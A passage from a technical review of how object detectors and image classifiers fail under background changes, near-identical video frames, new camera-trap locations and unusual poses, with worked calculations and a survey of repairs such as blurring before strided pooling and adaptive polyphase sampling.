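| Object on a background of the same class | 82.3 | 89.9 |
| Object on a background of a random class | 76.3 | 75.6 |
| Background only | 17.8 | 43.6 |

A random guess would be right 11 per cent of the time, so the network trained on nine classes did much better than chance from the background alone. A misleading background lowered accuracy by 6.0 points for the network trained on ImageNet and 14.3 points for the one trained on nine classes (the difference between the second and third rows). Comparing the original images with those on random backgrounds would have given about 20 points for both, but most of the ImageNet network's loss came from cutting, pasting and changing to another background of the same class.

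Xiao and colleagues report that a network needed the background to classify about 35 per cent of the images. They counted an image if the network classified the original correctly but misclassified the object on a random background. The pasting itself must have caused some of those errors, so the true share is probably lower. They also found that the network could misclassify 87.5 per cent of the objects as the class of the background, but this is a worst case, since they searched for a background that would cause this error for each object.

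More accurate networks were better at classifying backgrounds alone, but they also tended to lose less accuracy when the background was misleading. All of these networks date from 2020 or earlier. They are also classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture, so the background might matter less to a detector, which labels individual boxes.

### A compatibility score for objects and scenes

To test this on detectors, Zlotnikov and colleagues pasted COCO objects onto new scenes as part of the same project in which they moved objects within their own photographs. They wanted to know whether the loss depended on how well the object suited the scene, so they needed a number for that. They used normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which compares how often an object and a scene occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

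NPMI(o, s) = log[P(o, s) / (P(o) P(s))] / (−log P(o, s)).

P(o) is the share of photographs that contain object o, P(s) is the share that show scene s, and P(o, s) is the share that do both. The score is 0 if the object and the scene are unrelated, approaches −1 if they never occur together, and is 1 if neither occurs without the other.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 photographs contain a pizza, 10 show a pizzeria, and 8 show both. By chance, the two would occur together in 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002 of the photographs. The actual share is 0.008, which is 40 times higher, so the score is log 40 / (−log 0.008) = 3.69/4.83 = 0.76. In the real data, pizza scores +0.87 with a pizzeria, about 0 with an indoor pub and −0.18 with a zen garden.

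The real data came from running the detector YOLO-World on about 1.8 million photographs of 365 kinds of scene to find objects from COCO's 80 classes. Using a detector is a weakness, because one that relies on context may miss a pizza in a garden and so make pizzas and gardens seem less compatible than they are. The researchers also calculated compatibility scores using each of the five detectors they were testing. These scores were broadly similar to YOLO-World's, with correlations of 0.68 to 0.78, but the detectors could all share the same bias.

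### Plain and natural backgrounds

In the simplest test, Zlotnikov and colleagues left all the labelled objects where they were in 4,952 COCO photographs and replaced everything else with a plain pattern. The table gives averages over the five detectors. As in their displacement test, a score of 1.0 means no loss in AP50:

| Background | Score (range over detectors) | Missed detections | False detections |
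|---|---|---|---|
| Solid colour | 0.95 (0.87 to 1.05) | +13.3% | −41.4% |
| Smooth gradient | 0.91 (0.83 to 0.95) | +19.6% | −36.8% |
| Coarse, blurry noise | 0.82 (0.68 to 0.96) | +32.4% | −52.2% |

YOLO26M missed slightly fewer objects against a solid colour than in the original photographs, so a detector doesn't necessarily need a realistic scene. None of the three patterns depicts a real setting, yet the noise did much more harm than the solid colour, so texture alone can evidently hurt detection. The test removes only part of the context, because each object keeps its labelled neighbours. Part of the fall in false detections is also to be expected, since an empty background contains nothing a detector could mistake for an object.

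For the natural backgrounds, the researchers used 1,079 photographs with a single labelled object. The objects belonged to 30 classes, such as dogs, buses and chairs. Food was excluded, so pizza illustrates the score but played no part in this test. They pasted each object onto 30 scenes, ranging from incompatible to highly compatible, and used only scenes in which they could detect no other objects. These are the changes from the original photographs:

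| Detector | Score | Missed detections | False detections | All detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 0.81 | +90.2% | −60.8% | −44.2% |
| D-FINE | 0.87 | +151.5% | −33.2% | −31.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.89 | +227.1% | −41.8% | −34.9% |
| RF-DETR | 0.78 | +183.9% | −53.2% | −42.9% |
| YOLO26M | 0.93 | +158.6% | −47.8% | −36.3% |

Misses rose for all five detectors while false detections fell, so the detectors mostly missed objects rather than mislabeling them, as in the displacement test. Faster R-CNN had by far the largest rise in misses but still had the second-best score because it missed few objects to begin with.

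### From percentages to numbers of objects

As in the displacement test, the same number of extra misses is a larger percentage increase for a detector that originally missed few objects. The study doesn't give the original number of misses for this test, but the published percentages limit what it could be.

Each photograph contains one labelled object, so every detection is either that object or false. Let M be the share of objects missed in the original photographs and F the number of false detections per photograph. If misses rise by a fraction m, the detector finds mM fewer objects. If false detections fall by a fraction f and all detections by a fraction p, then

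mM + fF = p(1 − M + F), and therefore M = [p − (f − p)F] / (m + p).

For Faster R-CNN, m is 2.271, f is 0.418 and p is 0.349. If it made one false detection per photograph, M is (0.349 − 0.069)/2.620 = 0.107. It would have missed about 11 of 100 objects originally and 35 on the new backgrounds. The table gives the same calculation for all five detectors, along with the result if they had made no false detections, which is the highest M can be:

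| Detector | Misses per 100 objects, no false detections | Misses per 100 objects, one false detection per photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 33 → 63 | 21 → 39 |
| D-FINE | 17 → 43 | 16 → 40 |
| Faster R-CNN | 13 → 44 | 11 → 35 |
| RF-DETR | 19 → 54 | 14 → 41 |
| YOLO26M | 19 → 48 | 13 → 33 |

On these assumptions, the new backgrounds made each detector miss roughly 19 to 35 more objects per 100. That is a serious loss, but it varies much less between detectors than the percentage increase in missed objects, which ranges from 90 to 227 per cent. Faster R-CNN has the largest percentage increase mainly because it missed the fewest objects to begin with.

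Zlotnikov and colleagues report absolute numbers of misses only for nine retrained copies of YOLO26M, tested on 990 unaltered photographs. The copy retrained only on ordinary COCO photographs had 0.123 misses per photograph, close to the estimate of 13 per 100. However, the misses may not have been counted independently of AP50, because the two add up to exactly 1 for all nine copies.

The rise in misses also depends on which objects and scenes the researchers used. When they took a random object from each photograph and included all 80 classes, misses rose by only 24 to 72 per cent. They also tried two other ways of ranking the scenes. One compared only the spelling of the object's and the scene's names, which amounts to choosing scenes at random, and misses rose by 40 to 126 per cent. The other used the raw frequency with which object and scene occurred together, and misses rose by about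 20 per cent for two detectors and fell by 2 to 15 per cent for the other three. The total number of detections fell by at least 31 per cent in both tests, which supports the researchers' conclusion that the suppression of detections doesn't depend on the measure of compatibility. However, the change in the number of missed objects did depend on the measure.

### Missing boxes or low scores

To find out whether the lost objects had no usable box or only a low-scoring one, the researchers used the same check as for moved objects: they counted the objects with a box that overlapped enough and scored at least 0.01. They ranked the pairs of object and scene by compatibility and divided them into fifths:

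| Compatibility score | Objects with a usable box | Mean confidence of the box |
|---|---|---|
| −0.40 to −0.19 | −22.5% | −3.3% |
| −0.19 to −0.11 | −7.3% | +0.3% |
| −0.11 to −0.05 | −3.6% | +0.8% |
| −0.05 to 0.04 | −5.9% | +0.7% |
| 0.04 to 0.74 | −9.9% | −0.6% |

In the least compatible scenes, more than a fifth of the usable boxes disappeared, while the confidence of the others hardly changed. Moving an object within its own photograph had removed only 0.9 per cent of the boxes. A foreign scene disrupted these detectors far more than a new position in the same scene, whereas Biederman's students found both equally difficult. The middle row helps to rule out pasting as the main cause, because the researchers used the same method for every scene, yet only 3.6 per cent of the boxes disappeared in the middle fifth.

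Missing boxes and low scores are less distinct than the table suggests, because a box whose score falls from 0.6 to 0.009 counts as missing even though the detector may still have produced it. The confidence column also includes only objects that had a usable box both before and after the change, so it leaves out the most affected objects. On the plain backgrounds, boxes and confidence fell by similar amounts (8.4 and 6.3 per cent for noise, 2.8 and 3.0 for solid colour). The results are good evidence that slightly lowering the usual cut-off of 0.25 would not recover most of the objects lost in incompatible scenes, but they don't show that the network had failed to respond to those objects.

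### The decline in highly compatible scenes

Detectors did best in the middle of the compatibility scale, where objects and scenes occur together about as often as chance would predict. They did somewhat worse in the most compatible scenes, where one would expect them to do best.

Zlotnikov and colleagues found the same pattern in unedited COCO photographs, where pasting can't be the cause. They used a classifier to label the scene in each photograph, scored how compatible each of 36,335 labelled objects was with its scene, and again divided the objects into fifths. Compared with the middle fifth, detectors missed 29 to 66 per cent more objects in the least compatible fifth and 8 to 23 per cent more in the most compatible. But each fifth contains different objects, and the comparison doesn't match them for class, size or crowding. Books in a library, for example, are highly compatible with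 their setting, but they are also thin, numerous and packed together.

The researchers suggest that detectors learn in detail how an object looks against a familiar background. A car pasted onto a street may have the wrong lighting, size or angle, and this mismatch may matter more than it would in a scene where the detector hasn't learned how cars look. This is a conjecture, since they didn't vary the lighting, size or angle within compatible scenes to see whether detection recovered. It doesn't explain well why the decline also occurred in unedited photographs, where a car on a street has the right lighting and size.

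The score itself may be partly responsible, because common objects can't score highly with any scene. Suppose that all 365 kinds of scene are equally common and that people appear in half of all photographs. Even a kind of scene that always contained people would score only log 2 / log 365 = 0.12 with "person". An object that appears in 1 per cent of photographs could reach log 100 / log 365 = 0.78. The top of the scale must therefore contain mostly rarer objects in specialised scenes, and if detectors find those classes harder, accuracy will fall there even if the background has no effect. Comparing accuracy on the same set of objects at each score, within a range that they all cover, would test this.

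### A seal detector that coped well

Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025) got quite different results in *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*. They trained YOLOv9 to find harbour seals in drone photographs of Glacier Bay, Alaska. They then cut the seals out of the 44 test images in which it had found one with a confidence of at least 0.40, and pasted them onto 15 generated backgrounds, including a desert, an office and a city. YOLOv9 lost the detection in only 42 of the 660 resulting images (6.4 per cent).

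The failures were concentrated on beaches (14), rocks (8) and snow (7), while the office, the city and the desert caused almost none. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues suggest that sand, rocks and snow sometimes obscured the seal's features. Similarly, among plain backgrounds, noise did more harm than a solid colour. An implausible setting can't explain the failures, because a beach is a far more natural place for a seal than an office.

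The true rate of missed seals is probably higher than 6.4 per cent, because an image counted as a failure only if no detections remained in it. An image still counted as a success if the detector lost one of two seals, or if it missed the seal but labelled a cloud as one. Such false detections occurred particularly on the cloudy and studio backgrounds. Even so, the gap between this rate and the 19 to 35 extra misses per 100 objects estimated for the COCO detectors is large, and it has several possible explanations.

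The choice of images explains part of the difference between the seal study and the COCO test. The seal study used only images in which the detector had already succeeded, with an average confidence of about 0.70, while the COCO test included objects that were barely detectable in their original setting. Object size may matter too. On the noise background, small COCO objects lost 22.0 per cent of their usable boxes, compared with 8.4 per cent for objects of all sizes. The seal study doesn't break its results down by size.

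The COCO detectors mostly missed objects instead of mislabeling them, so the number of classes may not explain the difference, even though a detector with one class can't confuse a seal with a dog. Xiao and colleagues also trained classifiers on the same photographs with either 9 or 144 classes. With 144 classes, the loss from misleading backgrounds was 13.3 points, 2.3 less than with 9. This is some evidence that having more classes doesn't in itself make a network more dependent on backgrounds, though nobody tested a single class.

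A better explanation may be that the ice in the seal detector's training photographs was useless for locating seals, because it surrounded every empty patch as well. In COCO, by contrast, water is a good clue to a boat. Varied training backgrounds can't be the reason, because the seal detector had hardly any. Its training photographs came from one national park, and the researchers had kept only those with a seal on floating ice.

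Xiao and colleagues provide indirect support for this. When they trained a classifier on objects with random backgrounds, so that the background gave no clue to the class, its accuracy varied by at most 3.8 points across five kinds of background. Increasing the number of ordinary training photographs, from a quarter of their basic dataset to four times its size, had no noticeable effect on how much a classifier depended on the background. On this evidence, whether the training backgrounds predict the class matters more than the number of pictures. For the seals this remains a guess, but one could test it by adding animals from other habitats to the training data.

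### When context and appearance disagree

A detector that ignored context altogether would avoid these failures but would lose a great deal elsewhere. Bomatter and colleagues built a model, CRTNet, that uses context when it needs to. It makes one prediction from the object alone and another from the object and its surroundings together, then combines them:

y = p · y_object + (1 − p) · y_context.

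The weight p, between 0 and 1, is the model's confidence in the prediction from the object alone. Suppose a mug is lying in a bathtub. The probability of "mug" is 0.9 from the object alone and 0.3 when the surroundings are included. If the mug is large and sharp and p is 0.8, the combined probability is 0.78, close to the prediction from the object alone. If the mug is blurred and p is 0.2, the combined probability is 0.42, closer to the prediction that includes the surroundings.

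The table compares CRTNet with DenseNet, a network that sees only the object and a few pixels around it. CRTNet uses the same type of network to extract its features. The figures are percentages of correct names, on the same pictures that people saw:

| Object size (degrees) | Original photograph, CRTNet | Original photograph, DenseNet | Wrong background, CRTNet | Wrong background, DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
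| 0.5 to 1 | 50.2 | 13.1 | 10.6 | 11.2 |
| 1.75 to 2.25 | 78.4 | 45.4 | 41.2 | 39.7 |
| 3.5 to 4.5 | 91.5 | 67.1 | 51.1 | 55.4 |
| 7 to 9 | 92.9 | 74.9 | 66.4 | 63.5 |

In the original photographs, CRTNet was 18 to 37 points more accurate, with the largest gain for the smallest objects. On wrong backgrounds, the two differed by at most about 4 points. Even for objects of 3.5 to 4.5 degrees, the size at which CRTNet compared least well, using context would raise overall accuracy as long as fewer than about 85 per cent of objects were in the wrong setting. These results strongly support using context, especially for small objects. The same should apply to blurred or half-hidden objects, though these experiments don't measure that.

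CRTNet differs from DenseNet in more than its use of context, so some of its gain may have other causes. The weighting didn't fully protect it from misleading backgrounds. Its accuracy on the largest objects fell from 83.0 per cent with almost no background to 66.4 per cent with a wrong one. The 85 per cent figure also gives all errors equal weight, even though some rare sights, such as a cow on a motorway, are dangerous to miss.

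CRTNet also receives the correct box in advance, while the COCO detectors often produced no usable box in an incompatible scene. Weighing two predictions can't help with an object that the detector never proposes. A detector would have to apply the same principle earlier, when it decides whether anything is there. Suitable surroundings could raise the score of a faint or partly hidden shape, but unsuitable ones should not cancel a clear view of an object.

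## What natural video and photographs show

Pasting, inpainting and replacing backgrounds all leave marks that could themselves cause detection errors. Unedited footage has no such marks, so they can't explain why a detector finds a dog in one video frame and misses it in the next when the two frames look the same to a person. But researchers have less control over unedited footage, because when an object moves, its angle, lighting and sharpness usually change too.

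### Near-identical frames

Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019), in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, took frames from two collections of labelled videos, ImageNet-Vid and YouTube-BoundingBoxes. From each video they picked one random frame, the anchor, and up to ten frames on either side, all within about 0.3 seconds. Frames this close can still differ a lot if the camera swings or an animal runs, so four trained reviewers compared 71,660 pairs. They rejected a pair if it showed significant motion or a clear change in background or blur, or if a distinctive feature, such as a dog's face, was visible in only one frame. They then reviewed the rejected and doubtful pairs together and kept only those that most of them considered similar. This left 3,139 anchors, with a median of 20 similar frames each.

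A classifier gets credit for an anchor only if it labels every similar frame correctly:

worst-frame accuracy = average over anchors of the minimum over similar frames b of [f(b) = correct label],

where the square brackets again count 1 for true and 0 for false. For detectors, Shankar and colleagues replaced each anchor with the similar frame that gave the lowest average precision (AP). These are results for ImageNet-Vid:

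| Model | Measure | Anchor frames | Worst similar frames | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | % correct | 67.5 | 52.5 | 15.0 |
| ResNet-152, also trained on the video collection | % correct | 84.8 | 70.2 | 14.6 |
| Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 | AP | 62.8 | 48.8 | 14.0 |
| The same, ignoring class names | AP | 76.6 | 64.2 | 12.4 |
| Faster R-CNN with ResNet-101 | AP | 63.1 | 50.6 | 12.5 |
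| The same, ignoring class names | AP | 77.8 | 66.3 | 11.5 |

Ignoring class names hardly reduces the drop for either detector, so most of the loss must come from missing or misplaced boxes. In the tests with moved objects and new backgrounds, detectors also missed objects more often than they misnamed them.

As with the one-pixel shifts, the drops come from picking the worst of many versions, so they don't measure the loss to expect in ordinary video. In at least 14.6 per cent of the clips, ResNet-152 labelled the anchor correctly but got at least one of about 20 near-identical frames wrong.

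Gu, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness*, used a measure closer to the ordinary risk. They took classifiers that had labelled an anchor a correctly and calculated the chance that they would also label a single neighbouring frame b correctly:

P(f(b) = correct label | f(a) = correct label).

According to Shankar and colleagues, the best classifiers in that study lost only about 3 per cent in accuracy over 0.3 seconds. If each of 20 neighbouring frames had an independent 3 per cent chance of an error, 46 per cent of clips would contain at least one error (1 − 0.97²⁰ = 0.46). On the checked frames from the same YouTube collection, ResNet-152 made an error in 15 per cent of clips. The errors therefore seem concentrated in a minority of difficult clips.

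Gu and colleagues didn't have people check their frames, so some neighbouring frames may really have looked different. Shankar and colleagues did, and it made a small difference. Without the check, ResNet-152's drop on ImageNet-Vid would have been 16.2 points instead of 14.6. They also left out each of the three types of frame that video compression produces, one type at a time. The drop was still 10.2 to 14.4 points, so compression is at most part of the explanation.

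### Are small shifts responsible?

Gu and colleagues tested 24 trained networks on both artificial changes and video. Across the networks, stability under small shifts correlated at 0.97 with stability between video frames. Shift tests therefore predict well which networks will be steadier on real footage.

This is much weaker evidence that shifts cause the errors in the footage. Stability under changes in colour saturation correlated with video stability almost as well, at 0.96. Half of the networks had trained on ImageNet first, and all of these were more accurate than any of the others. Any ability that improves with general training would separate the two groups and so correlate highly with video stability.

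The checked frames also cannot establish which change causes a failure. Reviewers removed the pairs with obvious changes, but slight changes in pose, blur, lighting and position remain, and they occur together. The traffic light that a detector found in one frame and missed in the next is a rare case where researchers traced the cause, and they had to shift the image artificially to do it. Natural video is evidence that these failures can occur in unedited images, but controlled tests are better for finding the causes.

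### How to measure flicker

When a detector repeatedly finds and loses an object, the box around the object flickers on the screen. *Albireo* (2026), which describes a video object detection system for small devices, defines flicker as a brief miss of an object that remains visible. The object's score falls below the cut-off in one frame, for example because of blur or a change of light, and then recovers. *A Real-Time Diminished Reality Approach to Privacy in MR Collaboration* (2025) reports that objects popped in and out of view in its mixed-reality prototype, which used a YOLO model to find private objects and remove them from a shared view. This happened as the model's confidence rose and fell.

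Common scores largely ignore flicker. *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (2025) notes that most YOLO benchmarks still test individual images. Even video tests can miss it: *When Predicting Nothing Beats SAM 3* (2026) points out that the usual score for outlining objects in video is calculated for each frame separately and then averaged. An alternative is to compare the frames in which a model reports an object with those in which the object is present:

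temporal overlap = frames in both sets / frames in either set.

If a cup is visible in all 100 frames of a clip and a detector reports it in 90, the temporal overlap is 0.90 whether the ten missed frames are consecutive or isolated. Detection flickers far more when the misses are isolated, so a measure of flicker must also count the interruptions.

*Harnessing Meta-Learning for Controllable Full-Frame Video Stabilization* (2025) measures the overlap between an object's boxes in consecutive frames. This detects a box that jumps around but also penalises real movement, because even perfect boxes overlap less when the object moves between frames. The measure works best when the object and camera are nearly still, or after correcting for their motion.

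*Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (2026) tested the effect of such a correction on drone footage, using SegEarth-OV, a model that labels every pixel. On average, 30.25 per cent of pixel positions changed label between consecutive sampled frames. After the researchers used depth and camera position to match points on the ground, the figure was still 26.24 per cent, so camera motion explained only about an eighth of the changes. This rate is high, but it concerns pixel labels in five scenes and can't be converted into a rate of missed objects. There still seems to be no flicker rate for a current object detector on frames that people have checked.

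### What tracking hides

Many video systems pass the detector's boxes to a tracker, which links boxes that probably belong to the same object and can fill in frames where the detector missed it. *Revisiting Multi-Object Tracking Baselines* (2026) fills gaps of up to 10 frames in dance videos and up to 20 in sports videos by placing boxes along a straight line between the ones before and after. It also deletes very short tracks, and all its published scores are calculated after these changes. If the detector finds a dancer in frames 1 to 40 and 51 to 90, the tracker can add boxes for the ten frames in between. A viewer would then see no flicker, and if the dancer moved steadily, the misses would barely affect the score.

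This method requires the position where the object reappears, so a car that has to brake now can't use it. *Albireo* works on live video and keeps a missed object for at most two consecutive frames on which the detector runs, and only if the object's last detection scored at least 0.5. It needs such a rule because tracking can also make flicker worse. Some trackers drop an object after one miss and then wait for several new detections before reporting it again, so a one-frame gap becomes several frames long. Longer gaps remain a problem, and *Tracking the Unseen* (2026) notes that missed detections can break an object's track into pieces that predicting its motion can't rejoin.

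Whether flicker matters depends on the use. *Smart Surveillance* (2024) tested systems that decide which parts of a security video to store. When the camera image jittered by up to 4 pixels, the systems based on a detector still stored at least 97.7 per cent of the frames that mattered. One of these systems ran its detector on only one frame in eight, so it must have also stored frames around each detection, and an isolated miss did little harm. But storing neighbouring frames doesn't help when the angle or lighting makes the detector miss an object in all of them. The small detector YOLO11n missed a car seen from directly above in a dark part of a car park throughout a four-second event, and the system stored none of it.

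### Wildlife cameras in new places

Camera traps provide a natural version of background substitution. These fixed cameras take pictures when they sense heat or movement, so the background hardly changes and no photographer chooses the framing. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, used 57,868 pictures from 20 cameras in the American Southwest. They trained models on pictures from ten locations, then tested them on pictures from the same locations on other days and on pictures from nine new locations. The overall mix of species was similar in both tests.

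The classifier was Inception-v3 and the detector was Faster R-CNN, here with a ResNet-101 backbone. Both had trained on other photographs first:

| Task | Measure | Familiar locations | New locations | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the animal from the whole picture | % correct | 80.9 | 59.0 | 22.0 |
| Name it from a crop around the animal | % correct | 91.9 | 80.4 | 11.4 |
| Detect it in single pictures | AP50 | 77.1 | 70.2 | 6.9 |
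| Detect it, using the most confident picture in each sequence | AP50 | 84.8 | 84.1 | 0.7 |

Cropping removed most of the background and halved the classifier's drop in accuracy at new locations. This fits the idea that the classifier had learned to rely on familiar surroundings, but cropping also makes the animal larger in the network's input, which itself improves accuracy. The remaining 11-point drop could come from background left inside the crop or from differences between the cameras, some of which used infrared light and others a white flash. More pictures from the same ten locations would probably not have closed the gap. Accuracy on crops from new locations was 80.6 per cent with a quarter of the training pictures, 83.0 with half and 83.4 with all of them.

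The detector coped better with new locations than the classifier did. The cameras took one to five pictures per trigger, about a second apart. When Beery and colleagues counted only the most confident detection in each sequence, the difference between familiar and new places almost disappeared, because the detector had often missed an animal in one picture and found it in another. A tracker can hide a brief miss in a video in the same way. This is an easier test, though, because one good detection is enough even if the detector misses a second animal. To find 95 per cent of the animals, a user would also have had to accept detections of which only 1 per cent were correct.

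The loss of about 7 points on single pictures looks small compared with the results for COCO objects pasted onto new backgrounds, though the scores measure different things. One would expect a smaller loss, because another patch of the same desert is a much more ordinary setting for a coyote than many of the pasted scenes were for their objects.

Moving a model to a different region can lower accuracy more. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, report that accuracy sometimes falls catastrophically, and attribute this to both new backgrounds and species missing from the training data. They propose using one general animal detector everywhere and training only the classifier on local pictures, which is sensible because detection had transferred better. *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019) set a public contest with new regions and partly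 different species. This is closer to what biologists need, but it makes the effect of the background harder to isolate.

*WildIng* (2026) tests animal recognition on the original pictures and on pictures from the African savanna. The difficulties it lists include poor light, motion blur, vegetation in front of the animal and extreme close-ups. These difficulties vary from camera to camera along with the background, so even pictures from fixed cameras don't isolate the background's effect.

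### Household objects in unusual rooms and poses

Researchers can also ask people to take unusual photographs. For *ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019), thousands of online workers photographed objects in their own homes. Instructions in a phone app specified which of four rooms to use, how to turn the object and which of three angles to photograph it from. The final dataset has 50,000 photographs of 313 object classes, 113 of which are also in ImageNet.

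Six networks published between 2012 and 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, on the classes the two datasets share. Seven people who named the objects in the scenes were about 95 per cent accurate. The networks were image classifiers, which gave each photograph a label but no bounding box, although Barbu and colleagues call them "object detectors".

To find out what caused the drop, the researchers compared ResNet-152's accuracy across rooms, object rotations and camera angles. On average, accuracy for a class was about 15 points higher in its best room than in its worst of the four, which they took as evidence that the background matters.

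This is weak evidence, because ranking the rooms by accuracy produces a gap even when the room makes no difference. Each shared class has about 164 photographs, or 41 per room. ResNet-152 was right on 29 per cent of photographs overall, so chance alone would give its accuracy on a class in one room a standard deviation of about √(0.29 × 0.71/41) = 0.07, or 7 points. The highest and lowest of four results differ by about twice that on average. Allowing for some classes being much easier than others, chance would produce a gap of roughly 12 to 15 points. For the three camera angles, chance would produce a gap of about 9 or 10 points, so the published gap of 15 points is better evidence that the angle matters.

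Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, argued that much of the original drop came from networks being marked wrong for naming an unlabelled object in the photograph. ImageNet photographs usually show one large object, while ObjectNet photographs often include several. Borji drew boxes around the labelled objects in all 18,574 photographs of the shared classes and gave the networks only the crops. Accuracy was 10 to 15 points higher than in the original study, and 20 to 30 points higher than in Borji's own run of the same networks on the whole photographs, which had scored below the original study. Accuracy on bananas, for example, rose from 27 to 70 per cent. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) also reports a solid improvement from cropping for newer classifiers.

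Cropping removes the background and the other objects, but it also enlarges and centres the labelled object, so the gain can't be credited to removing the background alone. A large gap to ImageNet remained after cropping. Some of it may come from the photographs themselves, since Borji found wrong labels and many objects that were hard for a person to recognise.

The best classifiers no longer show a drop of 40 to 45 points. *DINOv3* (2025) reports results for large networks whose final layer was trained only on ImageNet. DINOv3 scores 79.0 per cent on ObjectNet and 88.4 on ImageNet, a gap of about 9 points, compared with about 21 for its predecessor, DINOv2. The main model in *Perception Encoder* (2025), which learned from 5.4 billion pictures with text, scores 88.2 per cent on the ObjectNet classes shared with ImageNet, without any training on ImageNet's labels. It scores lower on ImageNet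 itself, at 85.4 per cent, but ImageNet is harder in one respect because it has 1,000 classes to tell apart. On all 313 ObjectNet classes, the model scores 79.0 per cent.

These scores show that classifiers have become much better at naming household objects in odd rooms and poses, but they don't measure whether detectors have improved as much at finding those objects. Borji suggested running object detectors on the ObjectNet photographs and expected them to do much worse than usual. Researchers could check this with the boxes from the reanalysis, at least for classes that also appear in COCO.

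## Repairs in architecture, training and use

Developers can try to make a detector more stable by changing its architecture, its training images or how they run the trained model. Most repairs target only one kind of failure, and many have been tested only on classifiers. Stability alone is also a poor measure of success because, as *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2022) points out, a network that always outputs zeros is perfectly invariant to shifts but useless.

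### Blurring before the stride

The oldest of these repairs, smoothing a signal before sampling it, comes from signal processing. Zhang showed how to do this without giving up max-pooling, which had worked better than plain averaging. Only the stride in max-pooling breaks equivariance, so Zhang blurred the output of the maximum before applying the stride.

Take the row 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 again, treated as a loop. The blur replaces each value with a weighted average of itself and its two neighbours, with weights of ¼, ½ and ¼. Moving the row by one place changes which half of the values the stride keeps:

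| Method | Values at every position | One half | Other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum only | 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 | 0 1 0 1 | 1 1 1 1 |
| Maximum, then blur | 0.5 0.75 1 0.75 0.5 0.75 1 0.75 | 0.5 1 0.5 1 | 0.75 0.75 0.75 0.75 |

Classification requires a stable average, and with the blur the average stays at 0.75 after the shift instead of doubling. But the highest value still falls from 1 to 0.75, so a detector with a cut-off of 0.8 would miss the shifted pattern.

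The same method works for convolutions with a stride. The network computes the convolution at every position, applies the ReLU, blurs the result, and then skips positions. This requires more computation, and the first strided convolution of ResNet-50 has such a large map that Zhang left it unblurred.

On ImageNet, blurring raised the consistency of ResNet-50, meaning how often two random shifts of an image receive the same label, by 0.8 to 2.1 percentage points, with wider blurs helping more. Doubling the number of layers raised it by only 0.6 points. Blurring also raised accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points, even though it removes detail. It helps even when the training images include shifted copies. In a VGG network trained this way on CIFAR-10, consistency was 96.6 per cent without blurring and 98.4 per cent with a blur five positions wide.

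Manfredi and Wang retrained two detectors with blurring in the backbone and repeated their one-pixel test on COCO:

| Detector | Unshifted AP | Worst AP | Best AP | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 36.5 | 35.3 | 37.5 | 2.2 |
| RetinaNet with blurring | 35.2 | 34.3 | 35.7 | 1.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | 37.6 | 36.5 | 39.4 | 2.9 |
| Faster R-CNN with blurring | 37.8 | 36.6 | 38.6 | 2.0 |

The gap between the best and worst average precision (AP) shrank by about a third for both detectors, so the output probably depends on position for fewer objects. But the gap shrank because the best scores fell, while the worst score hardly improved for Faster R-CNN and fell by a full point for RetinaNet. On these figures, anyone who cares about RetinaNet's worst-case accuracy would do better without the blur. The unblurred detectors were ready-made models, so differences in training may explain part of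 RetinaNet's loss of 1.3 AP.

Blurring was unlikely to eliminate sensitivity to shifts, because later nonlinear steps can restore the high frequencies it removes. Manfredi and Wang report that Azulay and Weiss also found blurring could lower accuracy, especially on photographs with a strong photographer's bias. Even after training on shifted copies, models remain sensitive to shifts in unusual images.

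### Letting the image choose the sampling grid

A standard layer with a stride of 2 always keeps the same half of the positions in a row. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020), by Anadi Chaman and Ivan Dokmanić, describes adaptive polyphase sampling, which chooses the positions based on their values. The layer computes all the possible samples and keeps the one with the largest norm, a measure of overall size. An image has four candidates, because the layer can start at an even or odd position both across and down.

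In Zhang's example, the two candidates are 0 1 0 1 and 1 1 1 1. The layer keeps the second because it is larger. After a one-place shift, the candidates swap places, but the layer still keeps 1 1 1 1. *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* replaces this fixed rule with one the network learns from data.

Singh, Bosilj and Cielniak (2026), in *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments*, compared this method with blurring and with a new method of their own. Their layer finds the strongest response in a map, centres the map on it and computes a smaller, smoothed version. These are the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with wrap-around shifts:

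| Method | Consistency (%) | Accuracy (%) | Time for pooling (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-pooling | 90.9 | 92.0 | 0.27 |
| Blurring | 98.1 | 94.3 | 0.41 |
| Adaptive polyphase sampling | 100 | 94.5 | 2.56 |
| Gaussian-Hermite sampling | 100 | 95.5 | 2.71 |

Both exact methods make pooling about ten times slower, although pooling is only part of a network's running time. The images are also only 32 pixels wide, and Singh and colleagues say their method's main limitation is the computation it needs on large feature maps.

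They leave object detection to future work, which would require more than changing the pooling layer. Centring every map on its strongest response gives the same output whether a dog is on the left or the right. That is ideal for a classifier, but a detector has to report where the dog is, so it would need to store how far each layer moved the map.

Adaptive polyphase sampling has a milder version of this problem. After a one-pixel shift, the smaller map it produces either stays the same or moves by one whole position. In a detector with a total stride of 32, a box could be off by up to 16 pixels even if the detector placed it in the middle of the possible range. For an object 40 pixels wide, the overlap would be 24/56, or 0.43, which counts as a miss. The detector can avoid this by recording which sample each layer kept.

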